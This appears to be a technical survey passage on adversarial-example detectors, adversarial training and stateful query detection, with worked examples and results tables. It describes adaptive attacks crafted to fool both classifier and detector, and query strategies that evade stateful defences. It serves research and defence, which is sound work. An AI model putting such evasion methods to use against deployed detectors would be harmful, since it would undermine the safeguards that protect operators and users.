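*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examines 13 defences. One of them, from *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* (Hu and colleagues), is a detector with two tests. The first adds random noise to the input and rejects it if the class probabilities change too much, which catches inputs that are too close to the decision boundary. The second counts how many gradient steps it takes to change the label and rejects the input if it takes too many, which catches inputs that are too far from the boundary.

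The linear classifier from the first section shows how this works. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate. The weight vector has length 5, so the score has a standard deviation of 0.5. For simplicity, let the first test count how often the label flips, and let each step of the second test cover a distance of 0.07.

| Input | Score | Label flips under noise | Steps to change the label |
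|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2.3% | 3 |
| Minimum-norm output | just under 0 | 50% | 1 |
| Label-only output | −0.15 | 38% | 1 |
| Fixed-budget output | −1.5 | 0.1% | 5 |

A detector that allows up to 10% flips and up to four steps accepts the original and rejects all three outputs. It catches the first two only through the noise test and the third only through the step count, so either test alone would miss one kind of attack.

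*The Odds are Odd*, a defence by Roth and colleagues that Tramèr and colleagues also examined, adds the two signals together. Its statistic for a wrong-looking input is

(average lead of another class under noise) + (lead of the predicted class without noise).

Suppose the predicted class of a clean image leads by 8 without noise and by 7 with it. The statistic is −7 + 8 = 1. For a PGD output whose lead falls from 30 to 15, the statistic is −15 + 30 = 15. For a Carlini–Wagner output with a lead of 0.1, noise might put the original class ahead by 4, so the statistic is 4 + 0.1 = 4.1. A threshold of 3 flags both attack outputs, the PGD output because it is abnormally confident and the Carlini–Wagner output because it is abnormally sensitive to noise. In a linear classifier the two terms always cancel, because noise that averages zero does not change the average score. The statistic therefore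 depends on how the network's scores depart from linearity around the input.

A faulty measurement can weaken such a test. Hu and colleagues' code counted the steps of a PGD variant that uses the gradient itself instead of its sign. Because the cross-entropy gradient is tiny for confident predictions, the count partly measures the gradient's size instead of the distance. Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have worked better with standard PGD.

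A detector can also learn the two signals from data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Detection Beyond Image Space*, found that larger perturbations usually come with higher confidence. On ImageNet, an existing detector that looks for traces in the pixels was 99.68% accurate on PGD but only 65.62% accurate on DDN, a minimum-norm attack. They combined a network that takes the image as input with one that takes a gradient reflecting the classifier's confidence, and reached 99.32% on PGD and 91.47% on DDN. Accuracy on DDN fell to 76.19% without the gradient network, but only to 91.07% without the image network.

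### When confidence stops being a clue

A detector that relies on unusual confidence should fail on attack outputs with ordinary confidence. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested this in *ML-LOO* on a CIFAR-10 network, using the Carlini–Wagner attack, whose setting κ controls how far the wrong class must lead. They drew κ at random from the odd numbers between 1 and 29, which gave the attack outputs about the same range of confidence as clean images.

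They compared four detectors:

- KD+BU estimates how common an input's hidden-layer features are in the training data, and how much the prediction varies when random units are switched off.
- LID uses distances to neighbouring inputs to estimate how many dimensions the data fill around the input.
- The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the hidden-layer features are from those typical of a class.
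- ML-LOO, their own, sets each pixel to zero in turn and measures how unevenly the effects are spread, both on the output and on units inside the network.

The table shows the AUC. For the detectors that need adversarial training data, that data came from the ordinary attack in the first column and from the mixed outputs in the others.

| Detector | Ordinary outputs, ordinary training | Mixed outputs | κ = 0 | κ = 50 |
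|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD+BU | 62.3% | 62.0% | 62.3% | 82.9% |
| LID | 99.0% | 64.9% | 44.5% | 81.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 96.2% | 64.0% | 64.1% | 96.6% |
| ML-LOO | 99.5% | 84.0% | 71.1% | 98.8% |

With false alarms limited to 5%, the Mahalanobis detector caught 95% of the ordinary outputs but only 14% of the mixed ones. ML-LOO caught 98% of the ordinary outputs and 42% of the mixed ones.

At κ = 0, LID's AUC fell from 99.0% in the first column to 44.5% in the third, which is worse than guessing. KD+BU performs identically in both columns, so the test images were probably the same, and LID apparently got worse because its training data had changed. A likely reason is that narrow errors differ from clean images in one direction and confident errors in the opposite direction. A logistic regression on such features draws a single flat boundary, which cannot easily put clean images on one side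 and both kinds of error on the other. Training on more varied attacks therefore does not guarantee a better detector, since the features and the type of classifier must also be able to represent that variety.

### Norm, budget and source model

Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, tested eight detectors on four datasets. Three of them respond very differently to the same attacks. NSS measures statistics of natural images and was trained only on PGD outputs. LID was trained on each attack separately, so its results are close to a best case. Feature squeezing, which needs no attack data, smooths or simplifies the image and rejects it if the prediction changes too much. The table shows the share of adversarial images each detector caught on CIFAR-10.

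| Attack and budget | NSS | LID | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ2, 0.25 | 7.38% | 30.53% | 73.59% |
| PGD, ℓ2, 0.5 | 13.72% | 77.97% | 45.36% |
| PGD, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 57.06% | 94.39% | 8.20% |
| PGD, ℓ∞, 16/255 | 93.24% | 99.22% | 0.20% |
| HopSkipJump | 21.42% | 88.34% | 84.16% |
| Square Attack | 1.49% | 85.76% | 17.82% |

As PGD's perturbation budget grows, NSS and LID detect more of its adversarial examples, while feature squeezing detects fewer. A larger perturbation leaves more traces in the image, but it also makes the classifier confident enough in the wrong label that smoothing the image doesn't change the prediction. Feature squeezing easily detects HopSkipJump's examples because the classifier mislabels them by only a small margin.

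NSS wrongly rejected 6.56% of clean images, and it rejected PGD outputs at the smaller ℓ2 budget only slightly more often. It rejected Square Attack's outputs less often than clean images, even though that attack, like the one used to train NSS, limits its changes in the ℓ∞ norm, and its budget was at least 32/255. NSS had been trained only on ℓ∞ PGD and had learned patterns particular to PGD, which Square Attack's square patches do not share.

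LID's false alarm rate ranged from 0.26% to 17.71% across rows, so its column overstates how well it handles the smaller budgets. DeepFool is also an exception to the general pattern, since feature squeezing caught only 39.18% of its outputs. The perturbations in these outputs may have been larger than DeepFool's usually are, since MagNet, which mainly detects large distortions, caught 57.33% of them but under 1% of PGD outputs at 16/255.

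Detection depends on the model an attack runs on as well as on the attack's budget. When Aldahdooh and colleagues computed PGD outputs at 8/255 on a substitute network instead of the target classifier, LID's detection rate fell from 94.39% to 2.78%, while feature squeezing's rose from 8.20% to 46.35%, probably because outputs made on one network cause less confident errors on another. A detector trained only on white-box outputs can therefore fail on the same attack at the same budget when the outputs come from a different network.

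The detector NIC appears to be an exception. It learns the normal behaviour of each layer from clean images alone, and it caught 100% of the outputs of all 21 attack settings on Tiny-ImageNet, with 10.09% false alarms. On CIFAR-10, however, its detection rates for the white-box attacks ranged from 43.64% to 100%. The perfect score on Tiny-ImageNet for such different attacks could also come from some incidental difference between the clean and attacked images, so it needs checking.

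### From one attack to another

A deployed detector will probably encounter attacks that were not in its training data. Yang and colleagues trained three detectors on Carlini–Wagner outputs and tested them on five other attacks. The JSMA attack changes a few pixels, one at a time.

| Tested on | LID | Mahalanobis | ML-LOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 99.0% | 96.2% | 99.2% |
| Boundary Attack | 99.1% | 96.4% | 99.4% |
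| JSMA | 98.4% | 95.7% | 98.4% |
| PGD | 76.3% | 81.8% | 87.9% |
| FGSM | 61.0% | 73.0% | 79.6% |

The results depend on where an attack's outputs lie, not on the access it needs. The Boundary Attack sees only labels, but its outputs lie close to the boundary, like those of the Carlini–Wagner attack, and the detectors transfer to it almost perfectly. They transfer much less well to PGD, even though it uses gradients, as the Carlini–Wagner attack does. LID's AUC on FGSM is 61.0% in this transfer test and 97.2% when it trains on FGSM itself, so Yang and colleagues overstate LID's performance when they conclude that all these detectors can recognise unknown attacks.

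Transfer can fail even between similar attacks. In Harder and colleagues' tests, a Mahalanobis detector trained on FGSM had an AUC of 100% on BIM, but one trained on BIM had an AUC of only 20.0% on FGSM, which means it usually gave the clean image a higher adversarial score than the attacked one. The detector based on the image's spectrum had an AUC of at least 97.3% for every pairing of FGSM, BIM and PGD. They tested transfer only within this group and between DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, so their results do not show whether a detector trained on one group works on the other.

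All these tests date from 2019 to 2021 and use convolutional classifiers, so they do not show how newer detectors, or detectors that protect transformers, respond to the same attacks.

### Are confident errors easier to detect?

*SafetyNet* (Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, 2017) describes a detector that records which units in a late layer of the classifier are active and compares this pattern with stored examples. Adversarial inputs that the classifier mislabeled with high confidence tended to produce more unusual patterns, while DeepFool's inputs, which it mislabeled by only a small margin, were sometimes hard to detect. The detector also transferred between attacks better than an earlier one that used a second neural network.

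Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, were much more pessimistic. They re-examined ten detectors and found six of them significantly less effective than their designers believed, even against an attack that was not designed to evade them. Some of the original evaluations had used FGSM and JSMA, which Carlini and Wagner consider weaker than their own attack.

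Two of the ten detectors learn to recognise adversarial images directly, and they caught nearly all FGSM and JSMA outputs. Carlini and Wagner then trained them on outputs of their own attack. On MNIST, the detectors still caught at least 98% of new outputs from that attack, but on CIFAR-10, catching 70% meant rejecting 40% of clean images. Since the training and test outputs came from the same attack, the dataset explains the poor CIFAR-10 result better than the choice of training attack does. On MNIST, the attack had to change each image by an average ℓ2 distance of 2.05. The distances on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are usually far smaller, which leaves less for a detector to find.

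Both papers found that small changes which only just cause an error can evade a detector that looks for abnormal images or activations. Confident errors are easier to catch with SafetyNet's activation patterns and with NSS but harder with feature squeezing, so the difficulty depends on what the detector measures.

Lu and colleagues in effect added a test for narrow errors by also rejecting any input whose second most likely class was more than a quarter as likely as the first. On CIFAR-10, this removed 7.22% of clean images and 63.22% of the outputs of a DeepFool attack designed to fool both the classifier and the detector.

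### Counting only undetected errors

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, use the name joint success rate for the share of inputs on which an attack both fools the classifier and escapes the detector:

joint success rate = success rate × (1 − detection rate),

where the detection rate covers only the successful outputs. Reporting the detection rate alone gives the system no credit for resisting the attack in the first place. If an attack succeeds on 10% of inputs and the detector catches half of those, the joint rate is 5%. If another succeeds on every input and the detector catches 90%, the joint rate is 10%, although the detector did better.

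In Harder and colleagues' experiment, BIM and the Carlini–Wagner attack both succeeded on 100% of images. The detector based on the image caught 93.5% of BIM's outputs and 51.0% of the Carlini–Wagner outputs, so 6.5% and 49.0% respectively fooled the classifier and evaded the detector. These rates understate the gap between the attacks, because the detector's false alarm rate differed between the two tests. The reported precision, the share of rejected images that were adversarial, implies that the detector also rejected about 6.5% of clean images in the BIM test and about 42% in the Carlini–Wagner test. If the false alarm rate in the Carlini–Wagner test had been as low as in the BIM test, far more Carlini–Wagner outputs would have evaded the detector.

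A joint rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate. A detector that rejects everything brings the joint rate to zero. Malinin and Gales set the threshold where the joint success rate equals the share of clean inputs rejected. Another solution is to fix the threshold on clean data, as Aldahdooh and colleagues did for feature squeezing and MagNet. In their tests, HopSkipJump and Square Attack both left the CIFAR-10 classifier with less than 1% accuracy, so their plain success rates are practically equal. Their joint rates are not:

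| Detector | False alarms | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 5.07% | 16% | 82% |
| MagNet | 0.77% | 99% | 6% |

MagNet learns to reconstruct clean images and rejects inputs that it reconstructs badly. It detects Square Attack's large patches but not HopSkipJump's small changes. Which attack is stronger depends on the detector, so a joint rate applies only to one pairing of attack and detector and cannot rank attacks in general.

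### Attacks that target the detector

The attacks so far target only the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for inputs that fool both models, generally by including the detector's score in the objective. The two-test example shows why this is possible. If the fixed-budget attack stops at a distance of 0.4, the score is −1, the mirror image of the original score. Noise then flips the label 2.3% of the time and three steps change it, as for the clean input, so the detector has no basis for rejecting the adversarial input.

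Tramèr and colleagues found outputs that fool real networks and evade their detectors. Roth and colleagues had reported that their detector caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation bound of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack to produce outputs with ordinary confidence and ordinary resistance to noise. It fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught none of its outputs. Another of their attacks, against Hu and colleagues' detector, reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, also with no detections.

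A detector may still force the attacker to make larger changes, which the minimum-norm distance can measure. Against the two detectors that Carlini and Wagner retrained, the attack succeeded every time, but the average distance increased. On MNIST it rose from 2.05 to 2.26 and 2.31, increases of 10% and 13%, and on CIFAR-10 it rose by less than 5%.

Chen and colleagues report a result that looks better for the defender. When they added their detector's loss to the Carlini–Wagner objective, the success rate on ImageNet fell from 77.80% to 7.00%. But the 7.00% may reflect a poor search, because they added the distance and the two losses with equal weight. Carlini and Wagner warn that the most obvious loss function often makes a detector look much more robust than it is.

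SafetyNet's results are open to the same doubt. On a task that asks whether an image and its depth map show a real scene, 9.9% of fake scenes passed as real undetected under a gradient attack on the classifier alone, and 16.3% did under one that also targeted the detector. But SafetyNet's detector is designed to give almost no gradient unless an input's activation pattern is very close to a stored example. A query-based attack, which doesn't need gradients, would therefore be a better check.

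## Attack outputs as data for adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches the classifier to label attack outputs correctly, whereas a detector learns to recognise them. An attack runs against the current weights, and the training step then changes the weights to lower the loss on the attack's outputs. The choice of attack therefore affects how robust the trained classifier is, and measuring that robustness requires a second attack. If both attacks have the same weakness, training can exploit it and the test will not detect the problem.

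### The min-max problem

Adversarial training tries to solve

minimise over the weights: the average over training inputs of max L(x + δ), with δ within the budget.

In adversarial training, the inner problem is to find the worst permitted perturbation of each input, and the outer problem is to fit the weights to the perturbed inputs. PGD is the usual attack for the inner problem. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports that PGD with N iterations makes training about N times slower.

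An attack seldom finds the perturbation that maximizes the loss, so the loss that adversarial training lowers usually underestimates the worst case. This estimate can fall because the classifier has become more robust or because the attack has become worse at finding harmful perturbations, and we cannot distinguish these causes from the training loss alone.

The loss that the inner attack reaches affects training even when its success rate stays the same. In the linear example of the first section, the size of the weight update is proportional to the probability of the wrong label. That probability is 0.50 for the minimum-norm output and 0.82 for the fixed-budget output, so the fixed-budget output changes the weights more, although each counts as one error. Correcting it also requires a larger shift of the boundary. Moving the boundary from a distance of 0.20 to 0.21 corrects the minimum-norm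 output but leaves the fixed-budget output, at a distance of 0.50, misclassified.

### The first-order stationary condition

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, measure how much the inner attack has left undone. Their first-order stationary condition (FOSC) is

FOSC(x′) = max ⟨x − x′, ∇L(x′)⟩, over all x within the budget,

where x′ is the attack's current point and ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. It is the largest further rise in loss that the gradient at x′ predicts. For an ℓ∞ budget around the original input x⁰, it equals

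FOSC(x′) = ε · ‖∇L(x′)‖₁ − ⟨x′ − x⁰, ∇L(x′)⟩.

Suppose the gradient is (2, −1), the budget is 0.1 and the attack has moved the input by (0.1, −0.05). The first term is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and the second is 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25, so FOSC is 0.05. The first coordinate is already at its limit, but the second can still fall by 0.05, which would raise the loss by 0.05 because the slope is −1.

FOSC is never negative. It is zero when the gradient is zero, or when every coordinate with a nonzero slope has been moved as far as the budget allows in the direction that raises the loss. In the linear example with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, the minimum-norm perturbation (−0.12, −0.16) has a FOSC of 0.20, while FGSM's (−0.2, −0.2) has a FOSC of zero. Both cause an error, but their losses differ by 0.22, close to the 0.20 that FOSC predicts.

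However, a weak attack can also have a low FOSC. In the rounding example, the logits are so extreme that the cross-entropy gradient, and therefore FOSC, is almost zero at the original input, before the attack has made any progress. FOSC also uses the gradient at only one point, so it cannot show whether the loss has a higher maximum elsewhere in the feasible set.

### FOSC compared with loss and success

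Wang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with PGD, attacked its test images with ten PGD iterations, and sorted the outputs into 20 groups by FOSC. Across the groups, accuracy fell and loss rose almost linearly as FOSC decreased. When they followed 20 individual images through the attack, FOSC fell steadily towards zero on all of them, while the loss levelled off at very different values. A loss of 1.5 may therefore be the maximum for one image and far from it for another, whereas the target for FOSC is zero for every image.

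They then trained networks with 20 PGD iterations at several step sizes. Steps of ε/2 and ε/4 gave the most robust networks, whose training examples had FOSC values closest to zero. The loss distributions were almost identical for all step sizes, so they could not be used to predict which network would be more robust. Varying the number of iterations from 10 to 40 barely changed robustness, FOSC or loss.

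FOSC was also lower early in training than later, so the attack easily found well-converged examples when the network had hardly learned anything. Wang and colleagues suspected that such strong examples were harmful so early. When they replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs, the final network was more robust.

### Tightening the attack during training

Their training schedule turns this finding into a rule. In epoch t, PGD stops working on an image once its FOSC is at or below

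c_t = max(c_max − t · c_max / T′, 0).

On CIFAR-10, c_max is 0.5 and T′ is 100, so the threshold is 0.25 at epoch 50 and zero from epoch 100. Early examples are weak, and those in the last 20 epochs are as well converged as ten iterations allow.

The table compares this schedule with standard PGD training and with a curriculum that gradually increases the number of PGD iterations. The last column is PGD with the margin loss.

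| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 iterations | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Standard | 66.31% | 48.65% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| Small | Curriculum | 72.40% | 50.47% | 40.12% | 35.77% |
| Small | FOSC schedule | 72.17% | 52.81% | 42.40% | 37.26% |
| Large | Standard | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Large | Curriculum | 77.43% | 57.17% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| Large | FOSC schedule | 85.03% | 63.53% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

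The FOSC schedule gives the highest robust accuracy in every column, but its lead over standard training depends heavily on the test attack. On the large network, the lead is 7.4 points under FGSM, 2.9 under PGD and 0.5 under the margin loss. An ensemble such as AutoAttack, which came out a year later, could shrink the lead further or reverse it. The curriculum's lead already reverses on both networks, where it beats standard training under FGSM but loses to it under the margin loss. A comparison of training methods therefore needs a test attack with a different loss from the training loss.

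### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM needs only one gradient computation per image, which makes it attractive for training. But training with FGSM can fail in a way that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Partway through, accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to about zero, while accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises.

They trained CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255 and tested them with 50 PGD iterations from ten random starts.

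| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
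| PGD, 7 iterations | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

Wong and colleagues conclude that a defender needs a strong attack for testing but not for training. The table supports the claim about testing more firmly than the claim about training, since PGD training still leads by more than four points.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) documents the collapse. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, FGSM had been an adequate inner attack, since PGD's average loss had never exceeded FGSM's by more than 5%. FGSM's success rate then fell because the attack had stopped working, but anyone tracking only that rate would have thought the model had become much more robust.

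### Why single-step training collapses

FGSM finds the worst perturbation only if the gradient stays constant throughout the budget. To check this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget around it. During the collapse, the average cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05. The gradient at the original image then gives almost no information about the loss a short distance away, so FGSM steps in a nearly useless direction.

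This can happen even in a shallow network. In a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, one filter had become an edge detector that amplified small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71.

The benefit of a random start is less clear. Wong and colleagues thought it helped by exposing the network to more varied perturbations, since plain FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD's perturbations to the corners of the feasible set, as in plain FGSM. Training with them gave 50.64% robust accuracy, against 50.48% with ordinary PGD, so variety was not essential. They argue that a random start followed by clipping makes the perturbation shorter, and the gradient is more reliable over short distances. With a random start, clipping and a step of 10/255, the average change per pixel is about 7/255.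 Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) gives a third explanation, that the random start helps training recover from a collapse. In that study, FGSM without a random start also produced a robust network, as long as a few batches of PGD training followed each collapse. The three explanations are compatible, and none makes the random start a complete solution. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start only delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it failed altogether at a budget of 10/255. Their remedy, GradAlign, penalizes gradients within the budget for pointing in different directions. It prevented the collapse even at 32/255 but made training about three times slower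 than with FGSM alone.

More recent work looks beyond the attack. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that a network has learned to respond to. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, instead tracks the weights, saving them and their running average every 100 batches. Between two successive checkpoints, accuracy under ten PGD iterations fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights' accuracy under PGD stayed at 44–46% throughout.

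Pan then evaluated networks with weights on the straight line between the averaged weights and the current ones. After the collapse, robust accuracy fell by 69–77% along this line, but the training loss never varied by more than 7.5%. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training does little to reverse the drift.

The measurements are convincing, but the explanation has gaps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw FGSM accuracy double, which should have lowered the training loss considerably and is hard to reconcile with the near-constant loss. The mismatch possibly arises because Pan's comparison starts from the averaged weights, whose loss may already be lower than that of the current weights before the collapse. Pan's theory also assumes a drift with no consistent direction, and Pan accepts that this assumption fails for plain FGSM training,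 the method used for these measurements.

Pan's practical remedy, which does not depend on the theory, is to check accuracy under PGD after every training epoch and replace the weights with their average if accuracy has dropped too far. Half the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this check, but none of four did with it, and the average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 49.62% for another single-step method, whose basic version takes 2% longer than FGSM training. Single-step attacks are therefore usable for training if a stronger attack is used to monitor the run.

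That attack must be strong enough to reveal such a collapse. After Pan's network collapsed, it had 86% accuracy against PGD with three iterations, but PGD with ten iterations broke it. A sudden rise in accuracy under a weak attack, especially to the level of clean accuracy, should count as a warning.

### Training on examples near the boundary

Some training methods deliberately avoid the inputs with the highest loss. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proposes Friendly Adversarial Training, which looks for the input with the lowest loss among the permitted inputs that the classifier gets wrong by at least a small margin. If the attack finds no error, the method uses the input with the highest loss, as standard adversarial training does.

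In practice, the method runs PGD and stops τ steps after the first error. In the linear example, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 and steps of 0.05, each step lowers the score by 0.35, from 1 to 0.65, 0.30, −0.05 and −0.40. With τ = 0, the attack stops at −0.05, where the loss is 0.72. Ordinary PGD continues to −0.40, where the loss is 0.91. The classifier gets both outputs wrong, and both are within the budget, so the two attacks have the same success rate but supply different training data.

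Zhang and colleagues argue that maximum-loss examples can end up among the clean examples of another class, which makes it very hard for a network to fit both. In a network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, a late layer's outputs for the two classes were well separated for clean images, heavily mixed for ordinary PGD examples and only slightly mixed for examples from the early-stopped attack. They report that their method improves clean accuracy while keeping robust accuracy competitive, and that it saves computation because many attacks stop early.

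They also prove an upper bound on the classifier's error rate under attack, based on these lower-loss examples, that is tighter than the bound for maximum-loss examples. The proof works because any misclassified example has a loss large enough to count as a full error. But a tighter bound on a given classifier's error rate does not show that training on that bound produces a more robust classifier.

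Max-Margin Adversarial training, which Ding, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses examples even closer to the boundary. For each correctly classified image, it searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification and trains on the result, so every image has its own budget. With two classes, the loss on such an example is always about 0.69, wherever the boundary is, so progress has to be measured by the distances instead of the loss. If the search overestimates an image's distance, as minimum-norm attacks can, training may treat the image as safe even though a smaller change would cause an error.

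The case for boundary examples is strongest early in training, when Wang and colleagues found that weaker examples helped. Later, a classifier may correctly label points just past its old boundary but still misclassify points farther from the original input that are within the perturbation budget. The test attack should therefore keep raising the loss until its iterations run out, even if the training attack stops at the first error.

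### Overestimated robustness in TRADES

TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, minimises

cross-entropy on the clean input + β · max KL(f(x), f(x + δ)),

where KL measures how much the predicted probabilities differ between the clean and the attacked input. The inner attack therefore tries to change the prediction as much as possible, without using the true label. A larger β gives more weight to robustness.

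Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* that TRADES training sometimes makes gradient attacks fail without making the network robust. The table compares two CIFAR-100 networks that differ only in the random seed.

| Run | Clean | PGD, 10 iterations | APGD, cross-entropy | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 23.93% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
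| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 19.24% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The unstable run is only half as robust under AutoAttack, although it has higher clean accuracy and higher accuracy under PGD. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, finds far more errors than either gradient attack in the table, a clear sign that the gradients are misleading.

Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. They trained ten CIFAR-100 networks for each combination of settings at a learning rate of 0.1 and counted the unstable ones.

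| β | Batches of 128 images | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The problem was much rarer on CIFAR-10, where one run in six was unstable at β = 1 and none at higher values. It affects any experiment that uses PGD to choose between settings or between saved versions of a network, because choosing by PGD accuracy would favour the runs in which PGD fails. It does not affect TRADES results that already come from AutoAttack.

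In unstable runs, FOSC rose sharply within a single epoch because PGD was no longer converging, while accuracy under PGD hardly changed. In some epochs, the network even classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones. When FOSC exceeds a threshold, Li and colleagues add random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. On runs that had been unstable, this raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.92% to 19.99%, close to the 20.09% of regular runs. Part of the gain may come from a second change, since they also don't save a network whose FOSC is above the threshold.

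A FOSC check takes little extra computation because the validation attack already provides the gradients. It would miss failures caused by vanishing gradients, which keep FOSC low, but a short run of Square Attack on saved networks covers that case.

### When a small test budget flatters the defence

Even a test attack that does not use gradients can give misleading results if it searches too little. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies models that score texts, such as those that rank passages for a search query. An attack edits an irrelevant passage until the model ranks it first. The simplest attack edits characters (by inserting, deleting or swapping them) and words (by duplicating, deleting or swapping them), and keeps the edits that raise the score.

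They trained one ranking model on passages with single edits of this kind and penalized it whenever an edited passage scored higher than the original. They then attacked it with two search budgets. The small search kept 8 versions of the passage at each step, tried 8 edits of each and stopped after 128 steps. The large one kept 16, tried 16 edits of each and ran for up to 512 steps, so it could try up to 16 times as many candidates.

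| Training | Success rate, small search | Success rate, large search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.16% | 99.66% |
| Adversarial | 9.28% | 78.01% |

Adversarial training appears to prevent 87% of the successful attacks with the small search, but it prevents only 22% with the large search. It still raised the average number of steps from 63 to 263, with failures counted as 512. The training mostly made attacks longer, and the small search stopped before many of them could succeed. An evaluator should therefore increase the search budget until the result stops changing, and report the number of steps as well as the success rate.

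Robustness to the attack used in training is also weak evidence of robustness to other attacks. Tamber and colleagues compared the character-and-word attack with sentence injection on a second type of ranking model. Sentence injection succeeds if an unrelated sentence raises the score of a relevant passage.

| Training | Average steps, character and word edits | Success rate, sentence injection |
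|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 122 | 21.1% |
| Character and word edits | 270 | 23.0% |
| PGD on the model's internal word representations | 168 | 20.1% |
| Sentence and query injection | 112 | 0.20% |
| These three and gradient-guided word swaps | 273 | 0.32% |

Training on edits more than doubled the number of steps an editing attack needed but did nothing against injection. Training on injection almost eliminated successful injections but made edits slightly easier. PGD training helped against both, but only slightly against injection. Only the combination gave large gains against both, so a defender who expects several kinds of attack should include each of them in training. The test should also include at least one attack absent from training, since a defence may work only against the kinds of change it was trained on.

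## Query records as data for defences

A detector that judges one input at a time can use only the finished adversarial example, but the operator of an online classifier can also record every query. A query-based attack adds a long series of slightly different versions of one image to this record, while an attack computed on a private copy or a substitute model adds only the finished input.

A stateful defence searches the query record for series of similar queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) tested one on a CIFAR-10 classifier that returned only labels. The NES attack and the Boundary Attack both succeeded every time. NES sent 325,200 queries on average and set off 6,377 alarms, while the Boundary Attack sent 14,720 and set off 288. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an attack computed offline would have set off none.

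Some attackers send queries without leaving a series of similar inputs. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers sent many emails through the spam filter of the security company Proofpoint, which attached its scores to the messages. They trained a substitute model on these scores and attacked the substitute. Such emails need not resemble one another, so a search for near-duplicates would probably miss them.

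### Stateful Detection

Chen and colleagues' defence, Stateful Detection, handles each query in four steps:

1. A neural network, the encoder, turns the image into 256 numbers.
2. The defence finds the 50 nearest encodings among the account's earlier queries and averages their distances.
3. It raises an alarm if the average is below a threshold.
4. The operator cancels the account, and the defence clears that account's record.

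The encoder is needed because a slight rotation moves an image far in pixel distance without changing what it shows. Chen and colleagues trained it on pairs of images. For an image and an altered copy, the loss is the squared distance between their encodings. For two different images, it is 10 minus the squared distance, or zero if that is negative. Two different images whose encodings are 2 apart therefore add 6 to the loss, while a pair 4 apart adds nothing.

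Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of the training images would raise an alarm if someone submitted the whole training set. At that rate, a customer who sends 1,000 unrelated images can expect one false alarm and a cancelled account, although a shorter query record would produce fewer false alarms. The researchers accept that a real service may need a lower false-alarm rate.

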